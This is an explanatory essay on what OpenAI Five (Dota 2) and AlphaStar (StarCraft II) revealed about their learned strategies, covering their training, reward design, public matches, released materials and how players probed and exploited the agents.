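# What OpenAI Five and AlphaStar revealed and concealed about their learned strategies

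## The two systems and what was made public

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are neural-network programs that beat professional players at two competitive video games in 2018 and 2019. OpenAI built OpenAI Five for Dota 2, a team game. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaStar for StarCraft II, a war game for two players. The programmers wrote the training procedure and, in OpenAI's case, some fixed rules for secondary decisions, but the agents learned their strategies in training. Each network stores these strategies in well over a hundred million numerical parameters, and nobody can work out a plan by reading them. People who want to know how the agents play have had to watch them, play against them, read the agents' own predictions, or alter something and see what changes. How much each method reveals depends on how the agents learned and on what the two companies made public.

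### The games

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps stream toward the enemy base along three paths, called lanes, and fight whatever they meet. Heroes gain gold and experience, largely by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and use them to get items and stronger abilities. Each base contains an ancient, and the game ends when one is destroyed. Towers and other buildings guard the way to it, and an enemy building that a team sets out to destroy is called an objective. A team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings and has to guess what is happening in the rest of the map, which is hidden by the "fog of war". *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), the technical paper on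 OpenAI Five, gives the length of a game as about 45 minutes. The agent made some 20,000 decisions in that time, compared with the usual 80 moves in a chess game.

StarCraft II is usually a one-on-one game. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings, and starts with a small base and a few workers. Workers gather resources, which players spend on more workers, buildings and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. The order in which a player makes units and buildings, called the build order, involves early commitments because resources spent on a quick attack can't be spent on growth. Fog covers this map too, so players send out scouts. Army types beat one another in a cycle, much as in rock-paper-scissors, so no single strategy is best against every opponent. Some games last an hour, but Vinyals, Babuschkin and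 colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe games of roughly ten minutes, with thousands of actions each and about 10<sup>26</sup> possible choices at every step.

### Policy, memory and reward

Both systems are built around a policy, a learned function that takes what the agent has observed and outputs probabilities for its next action. The program samples an action from those probabilities, the game advances by a fraction of a second, and the cycle repeats. This loop does not require the network to form a plan and then carry it out.

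The agent needs a memory because the current observation does not include everything it saw earlier in areas now hidden by fog. Both systems use an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next and updates it with each new observation. If OpenAI Five or AlphaStar has an intention that outlasts a single action, that intention must either be stored in the hidden state or arise again at each step from the current observation. The hidden state is therefore the natural place to look for plans.

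Both agents learned by reinforcement learning. As the agent plays, the training program gives it rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. The expected reward comes from the value estimate, which is the network's prediction of its own future reward. In OpenAI Five, the policy and the value estimate both used the output of the same LSTM. A separate output, the win-probability estimate, differed from the value estimate because OpenAI rewarded more than winning.

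The extra rewards make up what researchers call a shaped reward. A win in Dota 2 comes after thousands of actions, and a single signal at the end gives little hint as to which of them mattered. OpenAI therefore paid 5 points for a win but also, among other things, 0.006 for each unit of gold, 2.25 for a tower of the outermost tier and 6 for a barracks, and it took off 1 point when a hero died. Three adjustments followed:

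- Each hero's reward had the enemy team's average subtracted from it, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss.
- Everything except the win reward shrank by a factor of 0.6 for every ten minutes of play. A barracks that fell at minute 30 thus brought about 1.3 points, not 6.
- A setting called team spirit, written $\tau$, mixed each hero's own reward $\rho_i$ with the team average $\bar\rho$, giving $r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$. OpenAI raised $\tau$ to 1 over the course of training, at which point all five heroes received the same reward.

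When OpenAI Five destroys a tower, that alone does not show whether training favoured doing so for the points it earns or because it helps win the game.

Training also discounts rewards that lie further off. A reward $k$ steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^k$ of its face value, where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a little below 1. The weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, and multiplying by the game time per step, $T$, gives the horizon:

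$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames per second, so the time between actions, $T$, was 4/30 of a second, or about 0.133 s. Its final discount factor was $\gamma = 1 - 1/6300$, which gives a horizon $H$ of 0.1333 × 6300 = 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. A reward 14 minutes away still counts for about 37% of its full value, and a win 45 minutes away for about 4%. In the opening minutes, much of the training signal therefore came from the intermediate rewards.

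Published figures for OpenAI Five's horizon differ, partly because OpenAI lengthened it from 60 to 840 seconds during training and partly because publications used different measures. The post that introduced the system (OpenAI, 2018) gave half-lives, the time after which a reward counts for half as much. A half-life is about 0.69 of the horizon, so the post's five minutes correspond to a horizon of a little over seven minutes. Both measures describe how training weighted future rewards, not how far ahead the finished network looks.

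### OpenAI Five

OpenAI trained the agent in a single run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 through self-play, in which the agent played against current and past copies of itself. The opponent was the latest version in 80% of games and an older version in the other 20%, which kept the agent from forgetting how to beat strategies it no longer faced. When announcing the win over the world champions, OpenAI (2019) put the total at about 45,000 years of play. The parameters started out random, and the agent did not learn from human games. OpenAI used human data only when it varied the items heroes bought in training, drawing the substitutes from what people usually buy.

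OpenAI Five's final network had 158,502,815 parameters, 84% of them in a single LSTM with 4,096 units. Five copies ran at once, one per hero, with the same parameters but separate hidden states and an input marking which hero each copy controlled. The design had no explicit channel for messages between heroes, but it pooled part of the processed observations across the copies. The copies also received nearly the same inputs, because teammates see the same parts of the map through the fog of war. Some of what looks like teamwork may therefore come from copies of one network responding to almost the same data, without exchanging plans.

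At each step, a copy received about 16,000 values instead of the screen image. These values described the position, health and other properties of up to 189 units, along with items, abilities and nearby terrain. The copy received all of this at once, whereas a human has to click around the map and through menus to collect it. The network then chose a main action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and a target. It had between 8,000 and 80,000 options on average, depending on the hero. The agent reacted to new events in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with roughly 250 for a person in a simple visual test.

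OpenAI restricted the game somewhat. The agent handled 17 of the 117 heroes, and the matches excluded a few items that let a player control several units. Scripted logic, meaning rules written by people, covered some decisions as well: the order in which heroes bought items and improved their abilities, which items they kept ready for use, and all movements of the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes. A well-timed purchase by OpenAI Five is thus almost no evidence about its network. (Almost, because a prediction made by the network did help to settle which hero bought items for the whole team.)

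The name OpenAI Five also covers a series of agents. Dota 2 itself changed during those ten months, and OpenAI modified the network more than twenty times without restarting training, a procedure it called surgery. The April 2019 version won 99.9% of games against the August 2018 version, but they played under the newer rules, which favoured the later version. From May 2019 OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final setup. After two months, Rerun won more than 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five. Some of the published analysis uses Rerun.

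### AlphaStar in January and in October 2019

AlphaStar also exists in more than one version, and the differences matter more. The versions share a basic design. A transformer, a type of network that relates every item in a list to every other, processes the list of visible units, and its output goes into a deep LSTM. The network then builds the action one part at a time, choosing what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before the next observation. AlphaStar learned to open a game by imitating people and had no scripted build orders.

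To train the October 2019 version of AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues first used 971,000 replays by players in the top 22% to teach the network to predict each human action. From every replay they also extracted a summary of the player's strategy, which listed the first 20 units and buildings and recorded what appeared later in the game. They then trained the agent by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss. They did not discount rewards, so a win counted in full however far off it was. To keep the agent close to human play, they gave it extra reward in some games for following a strategy summary sampled from the replays, and throughout training they penalized it when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation-trained network. When it played against people, it received no summary and could choose its own opening.

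Its opponents came from a league, a population of agents trained side by side. Plain self-play can go round in circles in a game like StarCraft II: the agent learns a counter to its current self, then a counter to the counter, and eventually loses to something it used to beat. The league had one main agent per race, which trained to beat everyone, and nine exploiters, which trained to beat particular other agents and not to play well in general. Three of them went after the main agents and six looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole. The training program regularly saved frozen copies of all of them, almost 900 over 44 days. In half of its games a main agent $A$ met a past player $B$ drawn with a probability proportional to

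$$\left(1 - \mathbb{P}[A \text{ beats } B]\right)^p$$

with $p$ a positive constant. An opponent that $A$ always beat never came up, and the ones that gave it most trouble came up most.

Each finished network had 139 million parameters, of which only 55 million were needed to play. The value estimate was used only in training, when it also received the opponent's observations and so used information that the fog of war hid from the agent.

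DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of 24 January, describes the earlier version, which is the one that became famous. Its agents played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, and they read the properties of all visible units across the map directly, without having to move a camera. They trained for 14 days in a league whose members had different learning objectives, such as beating a specific rival or winning while building more of a certain unit. For the matches, DeepMind took the least exploitable mixture of league members and drew agents from it without replacement, so a professional who played five games met several networks that shared a name. If the opening changed from one game to the next, the cause may have been a change of network rather than one network varying its play.

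*AlphaStar*, DeepMind's announcement of 30 October 2019, lists what had changed. The agents now had to work through a camera view and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. They played all three races, with one network for each. The league started only from agents trained by imitation, with none carried over from earlier experiments.

### The matches

The December 2018 games took place in private, and DeepMind made them public the following month. *Replays of Nature paper version* (2019), a repost of the notes to DeepMind's replay files, gives their exact dates. The opponents were Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who normally plays Zerg, and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist. Battle.net is StarCraft II's official online server.

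| Date | Agent | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | Team of Dota 2 commentators | Won 2–1 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | OpenAI Five | Pain Gaming; Chinese Legends | Lost both games |
| 12 December 2018 | AlphaStar, January version | TLO | Won 5–0 |
| 19 December 2018 | AlphaStar, January version | MaNa | Won 5–0 |
| 24 January 2019 | AlphaStar, camera prototype | MaNa | Lost 0–1 |
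| 13 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 |
| 18–21 April 2019 | OpenAI Five | Public "Arena", 3,193 teams | Won 7,215 of 7,257 |
| 2019, published 30 October | AlphaStar, October version | Battle.net players | Won 61 of 90 |

The Arena figure includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some before play had properly begun. The Battle.net server picked opponents by rating, so a strong agent soon met strong players. The October version of AlphaStar won 25 of 30 games as Protoss and 18 of 30 with each of the other races, and the resulting ratings put it above 99.8% of ranked players. A poster in the forum thread *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019) matched the win counts to the replay files.

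### What the companies released

OpenAI's most useful release is the paper by Berner and colleagues. It lists every input, the reward weights, the training settings, the scripted rules and the results of the major matches, and it points to downloadable replays. The company also published blog posts and an interactive demonstration of the inputs and actions. An architecture diagram from OpenAI (2018) still circulates, but it dates from 6 June 2018 and shows an LSTM with 1,024 units, a quarter of the final size.

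DeepMind released more recordings. It published 11 replays with the January announcement, along with match videos and a visualisation of the whole second game against MaNa, which shows activity inside the network, some of the actions under consideration and the predicted outcome. The October paper came with replays of all AlphaStar's online games, the raw rating data, pseudocode for the training algorithms and a file detailing the architecture. The human replays used for imitation were already public. The agents in the ten December replays used no camera. DeepMind added the camera movements afterwards to make the games easier to follow, so they don't show what the agents were attending to.

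DeepMind later published a code package, *AlphaStar*, with network architectures and scripts for training on recorded games. The package omits the code for online reinforcement learning, the stage that took the agent from imitating human players to playing at grandmaster level.

Neither company appears to have released the trained parameters of its final agent as of December 2026, and this is the most important gap in the public record. A replay contains the commands an agent gave in one game. With the parameters, an outsider could put the agent in a situation they designed, record its hidden state, change a number in that state and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. Without a release, only OpenAI and DeepMind could run such tests.

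### Four different questions

"Understanding the agent's strategy" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. Suppose five heroes controlled by OpenAI Five gather and attack a tower.

- What does the agent do? The replay answers this. With enough replays, anyone can count how often the attack happens and at what stage of the game.
- What will it do next? A person or a program names the tower half a minute ahead and turns out to be right or wrong. A forecast can be excellent and still rest on signs that play no part in the agent's choice.
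- Which information and aims does the choice depend on? The heroes might have stayed away if an enemy had been in view nearby, or if towers had earned no points in training. Finding out means changing the situation, the reward or the network, and comparing the behaviour before and after.
- How does the network compute the choice? An answer would trace the steps by which some 16,000 input values and a hidden state become a high probability for "attack". It takes access to the parameters, and a method for making sense of them.

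## What players learned by watching and playing OpenAI Five

Most descriptions of OpenAI Five's strategy come from Dota 2 players who watched its games or played against it. OpenAI's own paper also describes the agent's playstyle by summarising skilled players' comments rather than by measuring it. Berner and colleagues call the playstyle "difficult to analyze rigorously" and add that the shaped reward probably influenced it.

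### The style

By this account, OpenAI Five's style changed during training. Early versions gathered their heroes for large fights instead of building up gold and experience for later. When the fights went well, they won in under 20 minutes. When opponents avoided the fights, they fell behind, could not recover, and lost, often after more than 45 minutes. Later versions gave more of the gold and experience to the strongest heroes, as human teams do. They still relied on group fights and pressed hard when well ahead, but when behind they avoided fights and gathered resources.

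The final agent played broadly like a human team, with a few differences. People tend to assign each hero to an area of the map and change this only occasionally, but OpenAI Five moved heroes back and forth far more often. Its heroes attacked at low health, when people tend to be careful, and seemed to pick moments when the risk was worth taking. The agent was also quick to use consumable items and slow-recharging abilities, which people save in case a better opportunity comes.

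Spectators also noticed OpenAI Five's early use of buybacks, which let a player pay gold to revive a dead hero without waiting. The pseudonymous writer gwern, who collected reactions to the match against OG on a Reddit forum, listed immediate buybacks among the habits commentators described. Irpan, who wrote about the match on his blog, wondered whether early buybacks have a value professionals had overlooked, or whether the bot was just playing oddly and winning anyway.

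In The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, discussed the strange habits of an early one-on-one bot. A semi-professional who tested the bot kept beating it and attributed his wins to those habits. A week later he lost, and he never won again, although the bot still had the same habits. Brockman concluded that they had never mattered, since training would otherwise have removed them. The same reasoning limits what anyone can learn from habits that look clever. A habit that survives training may help the agent win, or it may do too little harm for training to remove it.

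The habit that players discussed most was the "deathball", in which all five heroes move together and destroy one building after another. During the public Arena games of April 2019, someone asked in a Reddit Q&A hosted by nadipity, a member of OpenAI's Dota team, whether the agent could win any other way. A developer replied that its strategies were far more varied than that, and that the five-hero push stood out because the agent coordinated fights so well. The developer also thought that OpenAI Five greatly undervalued the push against people, because it had only ever played against itself, and its copies defended much better than people did. If so, the agent used the push against humans less often than it should have.

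### Five couriers and a fearless opponent

In PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* (2018), the players who lost the match of 5 August 2018 described an opponent that never hesitated. Fogged said that human teams walk up and wonder whether they are the stronger side, while the agent "would just instantly start attacking". Merlini hadn't expected its heroes to chase him so deep into his own territory as the first wave of creeps arrived. MoonMeander remembered being about to kill a hero when a courier flew in with a healing salve "at the frame-perfect moment" and the hero used it instantly, which he said no human could have done.

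A Dota 2 team normally shares a single courier, which the enemy can kill, but in that match every hero had its own invulnerable courier. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), published two and a half weeks later, traced the agent's "signature high-pressure playstyle" to this rule. The couriers kept bringing healing items to the front, so heroes at low health could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat and recover. The agent's apparent fearlessness was at least partly a result of this steady supply. Scripts written by people controlled the couriers and produced the perfectly timed delivery that impressed MoonMeander. The network's part was to use the salve straight away.

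OpenAI gave this explanation without comparing agents trained with one courier and with five. What happened next partly supports it. OpenAI began training with a single courier less than a week before the matches at The International, the world championship. After the first match, the games researcher Mike Cook found the bots "a lot less aggressive than before" (quoted in TechRadar, 2018). But the opponents were also much stronger and a third party had chosen the heroes, and either change could have made the agent attack less.

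In April 2019, after OpenAI Five had played with one mortal courier for eight months, commentators on its match against OG again described constant, intense pushes. The extra couriers therefore can't fully explain the pressure. Perhaps the agent had found other ways to keep an attack going, or perhaps it retained a habit from when it had five couriers, since OpenAI continued training the same network. The natural comparison would be Rerun, the agent that OpenAI later trained from scratch under the final rules.

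### Scripts, missing inputs and reaction time

Wards caused similar confusion. A ward is an item that lets a team see the area around it for a while, and OpenAI Five often put wards in useless places. In August 2018, OpenAI (2018) suspected that the cause was the network's design, which used one output to choose both where to move and where to place a ward. Wards often landed in the direction the hero seemed to be going, so the developers guessed that the output was serving mainly for movement, and they split it in two. By April 2019, players were seeing four wards in one spot. On Reddit, the developers now suggested that scripts bought wards whether or not the network had any use for them, and that heroes dropped them to free item slots for something better. They stressed that this was only a theory. One of them thought that the agent had placed wards much better in August, and called the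 matter a mystery. Susan Zhang, who worked on the project, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Playing Games With AI* (2022) how difficult it was to explain opaque results.

OpenAI Five sometimes lacked information that every human player had, and a spectator would take the resulting mistakes for gaps in what it had learned. In one of the August games, an opponent used Fissure, an ability that raises a temporary wall, to block a hero's escape. The hero stood still and died, and PC Gamer's reporter wondered whether the AI was confused. A commenter in nadipity's thread explained, and one of the developers agreed, that the programming interface that supplied the agent's observations didn't include the wall's position. The agent could detect a Fissure only when a hero tried to walk somewhere and took an unexpected path. It had the same trouble with Shrapnel, an ability that damages everyone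 in an area, so heroes walked in, lost health and walked out again. The developers also took a long time to realise that they had been preventing the agent from seeing and attacking a certain missile.

An instant counter can look as if the agent foresaw the attack when it only reacted at its usual speed. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds whatever was happening. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) pointed out that a person who has to decide when to cast an important spell may take a second or two. When someone on Reddit asked about moments when an enemy jumped into range and the agent disabled it at once, nadipity said this had less to do with reaction time than with the fact that nothing surprised the agent. When a person and the agent raced for something both expected, such as a bonus that appears on schedule, the person almost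 always won.

Mechanical skill doesn't fully explain OpenAI Five's strength. When OpenAI introduced the system in June 2018, the commentator William "Blitz" Lee rated its last-hitting (landing the killing blow on a creep to earn its gold) as about average, but its choice of objectives already matched a common professional strategy.

The restricted rules also affected the style. A commenter in gwern's thread noted that the usual answer to an early group push is split-pushing, in which fast heroes avoid the enemy group and destroy undefended buildings elsewhere. The heroes who do this best were not among the 17 available, which may be part of why OpenAI Five favoured group pushes. Merlini noticed that because the match excluded illusions, which are copies of a hero, the agent never had to work out which enemy was real before casting spells on it. OpenAI's testers also found that the agent put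 too much weight on capturing one particular tower when it played from Dire, the upper-right side of the map.

The cooperative games, in which people and copies of the agent played on the same team, show how easily observers attribute motives to the agent. After one game, the commentator Sheever told OpenAI that a computer-controlled teammate had given its life for her: "he believed in me." OpenAI had trained the heroes on a shared reward, so a hero might well die for a teammate if such trades had usually paid off. Her teammate might also have died in an attack that had nothing to do with her, and her account is consistent with either explanation.

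### What players found out about the one-on-one bot

Playing against an agent can reveal more than watching it, because a player can try something, see the response and try again. The number of attempts matters a great deal, as OpenAI found in 2017 with its first Dota bot, which played one-on-one. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the professional Pajkatt beat one version of the bot by buying a magic wand, a healing item, unusually early, luring the bot into a fight and then healing himself. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI added the purchase to the training games. Three days after Pajkatt's win, Sumail, the top one-on-one player, lost 6–0 to a later version and called it unbeatable.

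The company then let visitors to the 2017 championship play more than 1,000 games against the bot and beat it by any means they liked. Three methods worked:

- A player could draw the bot's creeps away just as they appeared and lead dozens of them around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell by attrition.
- Two cheap items, orb of venom and wind lace, made a player's hero much faster than the bot's at the start. This was enough for a quick first kill, and the player then needed only one more.
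- Very skilled players could kill the bot in the opening phase by landing three to five razes, short bursts of damage at a fixed distance, in quick succession.

Sumail had overrated the agent after six games. OpenAI expected such weaknesses to matter even more in the five-player game, where an agent would face far stranger situations.

Playing the bot also helped people understand moves that worked. Sumail noticed that it cast razes from where its opponent couldn't see it, which had a benefit OpenAI hadn't known about. A magic wand gains a charge when an enemy casts a spell in view, so casting out of sight denies the opponent some healing. OpenAI's staff misread another habit that same week. A new version lost a lot of health in the first wave of creeps, and they considered going back to the old one until they saw that the bot was luring its opponents into attacking too boldly. Further self-play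 taught the bot to counter the trick.

### The losses at The International

OpenAI Five met its first strong professional opposition in August 2018. On 9 August it won the first game against Team Secret, one of the best teams in the world, then lost the series once Secret adjusted to its style. Brockman, whose post The Register reprinted, added that it also lost to several non-professional teams the following week. At The International it lost to paiN Gaming in about 51 minutes and to a team of Chinese stars in 45.

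In both games, the agent fought very well and typically kept pace on kills, as PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018) noted. But it rarely matched the humans on gold, which comes from creeps and buildings as well as kills, and it fell behind when it had to move around the map and complete objectives. Against paiN, its heroes lingered outside the lair of Roshan, a powerful monster that takes a whole team to kill, and cast strong spells with few or no enemies nearby. OpenAI had varied Roshan's health in training so that the agent would learn that killing it was worthwhile. The visits to the lair may be left over from that training, but this is a guess.

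A viewer in a discussion started by gwern described a revealing episode from the second match. Around the 40-minute mark, all five of OpenAI Five's heroes were alive, and the Chinese team had only one left. This was the time to destroy the barracks, which permanently strengthens the attackers' creeps. Three of the agent's heroes attacked the enemy base, while the other two chased the last survivor to a distant part of the map and killed it. One of the two then hurried back to join the attack, but the other didn't head straight for the barracks. About ten seconds later the humans started to buy their heroes back, and the agent's heroes had to fight outnumbered under an enemy tower.

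Observers disagreed about what such episodes meant. The Register thought the agent had lost because it lacked long-term strategy, and Cook judged it very good from moment to moment but bad at large-scale decisions. The best evidence for this view is a guess gwern made after the match of 5 August, before the losses, that the agent might concentrate on the early game at the expense of later stages because its training method made very long-range planning hard to learn. If so, human players could gain an edge by surviving the initial rush, much as the two professional teams did when they won.

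Brockman told The Outline that one strange behaviour didn't prove a bot couldn't think strategically. People had drawn that conclusion because one of the bots kept using its ultimate, a hero's most powerful ability, at the wrong time in the second game. Brockman attributed the defeat to the quality of the opponents and to the rules, including the loss of the steady healing supply. OpenAI gave a slightly different account in its own post, within days of his comments. It denied that the courier change was responsible and called for more training, bug fixes and the removal of the remaining scripts. One of its developers later conceded on Reddit that long-term planning in strategy games is hard to separate from other aspects of play, and pointed instead to predictions read from the network.

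More training helped OpenAI Five. By April 2019 it had used eight times as much computation as in August 2018, and it beat the world champions. That win may not have settled the argument about strategy, because the champions never got it into the kind of game it had lost.

### OG's reading of the flaws

The first game against OG was even for some time. According to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros*, OG led by 19 kills to 16 after 18 minutes, before the agent broke into their base. OG's captain, Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, had thought the first game was theirs. He planned to split the bots up and exploit their flaws, one of which he thought was how they played around vision, meaning what each team can and can't see. OG had no chance to try this properly in the second game, where they lost towers within about ten minutes and the game after roughly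 20.

gwern therefore saw two possible explanations. OpenAI Five might have learned long-term strategy since August, or its early game might have become so strong that OG never got to test the later stages. There is also some doubt about how hard OG tried. GosuGamers' *OpenAI next TI champions?* reported that they seemed to be having fun, and a commenter in gwern's thread thought that they had played worse than at their last major tournament. They had little reason to study a game with 17 heroes that no tournament used.

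After the match another commentator, Purge, asked N0tail whether OG could win at least one of five further games. According to Irpan's transcript, N0tail said they would win one "for sure", more if they played ten, and very reliably if they could play 50. OpenAI had already arranged to test much the same idea in public.

### Arena

Arena was open to anyone, and OpenAI had frozen the network, so a strategy that worked once could work again. The agent lost 42 of the 7,257 competitive games, to 29 different teams.

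OpenAI Five's 99.4% win rate counts the 3,140 abandoned games among its 7,215 wins. Without them, it won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%, and lost about one game in 98 instead of one in 173. Berner and colleagues note that people often left games they were losing, so the lower rate is not necessarily more accurate. But an abandoned game shows very little about whether a strategy would have worked. Press reports confused the figures. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* combines the 4,075 wins with the 99.4% rate, and WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* treats the 42 lost games as 42 winning teams.

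The first human victory came after 459 games, when Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won in 45 minutes. After 1,000 games, only three teams had won. One team then won ten of the 42 human victories, and 28 other teams won the rest.

ONE Esports gives the fullest account, though a second-hand one, of how the ten-win team beat OpenAI Five. The players avoided team fights and split-pushed, each attacking along a different path. They killed the agent's creeps before the creeps could reach the players' base. In Dota 2, buildings take much less damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so OpenAI Five's heroes could gather at the base and still make little progress. The players used invisibility to escape ambushes and to get away after attacking buildings. They bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and once the agent's ancient was exposed, they destroyed it before the agent defended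 it properly.

This strategy avoided the group fights in which OpenAI Five was strongest. It also resembled N0tail's plan to split the bots up, and it worked even without the heroes best suited to it. The weakness against invisibility had already appeared in August 2018, when human players used invisibility to escape. Reporters at The International had seen the agent respond extremely fast when an invisible enemy reappeared, but that is a different skill from guessing where a hidden enemy is going. Brockman thought the agent could still learn to handle invisibility, whereas more training would not fix the weaknesses that came from scripts.

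GamesBeat quotes his overall verdict on Arena, that nobody had found "the kinds of easy-to-execute exploits that human-programmed game bots suffer from". The results support him. Players shared ideas on Reddit and Discord throughout, yet fewer than one team in a hundred won a game. The 115 people who won had an average rating of 6,500, at a time when 5,000 put a player at about the 95th percentile. Players had beaten the 2017 bot with some much simpler tricks.

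N0tail made a different claim, that a top team with enough practice would win reliably, and Arena barely tested it. The 3,193 teams played an average of 2.3 games each, far short of 50, and most were much weaker than OG. The best evidence for his view is the team with ten wins, which ONE Esports and WIN.gg both describe as a streak. Against an agent that lost about 1% of its completed games, a streak of ten can't be luck, so at least one group had found a method it could repeat. Brockman also drew a broader lesson, that future AI systems could be made "robust and hard to subvert". The streak is evidence against this, because someone who wants to subvert a system needs only one method that keeps working. OpenAI retired the agent from competition after Arena, and OG never played their 50 games.

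## What players learned by watching and playing AlphaStar

OG's captain believed that his team would beat OpenAI Five reliably if they could play it 50 times. TLO and MaNa each played AlphaStar only five times in December 2018, facing a different agent in every game. They and later viewers of the replays could describe habits that many of the agents shared, along with a few remarkable games, but nobody had the chance to get to know any single agent well.

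### The December games

By human standards, the agents built too many workers. Only a limited number can work at full efficiency at one base, and each additional worker brings in less. Professionals often stop before a base is full and build a second one. Irpan observed that AlphaStar's agents kept adding workers even when this delayed the second base, which left them with spare workers when an opponent raided. MaNa copied the idea in his live game the following month. He thought it worked well there, but he still wanted to try it against strong human players.

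One viewer who studied the replay of the fourth game against MaNa found that AlphaStar stayed at 48 workers for almost two minutes. It added one more when its third base was ready, and none after that. The viewer asked whether anyone could look inside the network for the rule behind the 49th worker. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, answered that it was very hard to know why AlphaStar did what it did.

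The agents also relied heavily on Stalkers, a basic ranged Protoss unit that can hit both ground and air targets. An upgrade called Blink lets a Stalker jump a short distance. A player with excellent control can use it to pull each damaged Stalker out of the front line just before it dies, so that it can keep shooting. Stalkers normally lose to Immortals, which are slow, heavily armoured walkers, and MaNa had plenty of them in the fourth game. The agent split its Stalkers into three groups and attacked from several sides at once, jumping away and returning until no Immortals were left. Irpan suspected that nobody without superhuman control could make such an army work.

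Other choices looked like plain mistakes. PCGamesN noted that the agents kept attacking up ramps, where defenders have the advantage, and didn't wall off the entrance to their base early on. One of TLO's opponents built a huge number of Disruptors, which fire a slow ball of energy that explodes and damages nearby units on both sides, and it damaged its own army with them. Vinyals explained that one agent in the league got a reward of 1 for a win and 2 for a win in which it had built at least one Disruptor. TLO had probably met that agent. If so, it built Disruptors at least partly because of a bonus that DeepMind had chosen, though a spectator might have concluded that AlphaStar had found a hidden strength in the unit.

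In the last game against MaNa, the agent put important buildings close to his base instead of its own and placed a pylon, a cheap supply building, inside his territory. The replay shows MaNa's first units stopping to destroy the pylon while the agent prepared its attack nearby. The pylon worked as a distraction, and some viewers admired it as a deliberate one, but the agent could have learned to build there because earlier opponents had also wasted time on such pylons. DeepMind had seen agents start a building and cancel it once an enemy scout had passed. This looked like a trick too, but Vinyals said it would be hard to know why they did it.

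Both professionals thought they had learned something about StarCraft. TLO told DeepMind that AlphaStar "takes well-known strategies and turns them on their head". MaNa said he had realised how much his own play depended on forcing human opponents into mistakes. He later gave an example of how this had hurt him. Human players who build a lot of troops early and little advanced technology usually launch an all-out attack, so MaNa prepared for one and neglected his economy. He realised only after the five games that the agents never fully committed to an attack and always kept their economy going while attacking.

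### Ten games against ten agents

MaNa made his discovery too late to use it, and it might not have helped much against the next agent anyway. The players faced a different agent in each game, so they could hardly adapt and had only one game from which to judge each agent. When MaNa praised the agents for using "different strategies across almost every game", he was describing the variety among agents in the league.

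The ten games are better evidence about how the agents were trained than about any one agent's policy. Several agents produced workers constantly and controlled Stalkers precisely, so these habits probably came from something the agents shared, such as the human replays they had imitated or the opponents in the league. A preference that only one agent showed, such as the one for Disruptors, may have come from that agent's own objective.

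The most important question the games left open was how well an agent could change its plan. After watching all ten replays, TLO and MaNa both thought the agents' choice of units was a weakness. MaNa called the agents stubborn about moving on to advanced technology. David Silver, who led the project with Vinyals, disagreed, saying many agents changed their units a great deal in response to what they saw. One episode that Irpan noted supports Silver. When MaNa sent in Dark Templar, which are invisible, the agent immediately began building Observers to reveal them. This shows that at least one agent had a counter to one threat, but not that it could rethink a failing strategy.

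In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, Irpan describes a better test that his friends suggested, in which a professional would play a long series against a single agent. The series would show whether the professional could find a weakness and keep exploiting it, and whether the agent would adapt to that opponent. AlphaStar could have adapted only within a game, because DeepMind had frozen its parameters. An agent that lost to a trick in one game would have been just as vulnerable to it in the next.

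### How MaNa won the live game

MaNa played his rematch in front of a live audience on 24 January 2019. His opponent was an AlphaStar prototype that used a camera view and had trained for seven days. The agent started well, sending in Oracles, fast flying units that are good at killing workers, and many viewers thought it had pulled ahead.

MaNa then loaded two Immortals into a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and dropped them at the edge of the agent's base. When the agent's army came back to defend, he picked the Immortals up and flew out of reach. When the army left, he dropped them again. The agent marched its whole force back and forth, though it could have left a few Stalkers at home. It could also have built a Phoenix, a flying unit that shoots down other flying units. Instead it made another Oracle, which can't attack air units. The raids gave MaNa time to build a large army of Immortals,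 which he used to win the game.

In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) considers three explanations for the prototype's loss to MaNa: the agent struggled to manage the camera, it had trained too little, or all the agents had obvious weaknesses and MaNa had finally found one. Korzekwa leans toward the first two. The prototype seemed less likely than the December agents to split its army, as one might expect if it had to remember what was happening off screen. It had also trained for only as long as the agents that played TLO, which lost 94% of their league games against the agents that later beat MaNa.

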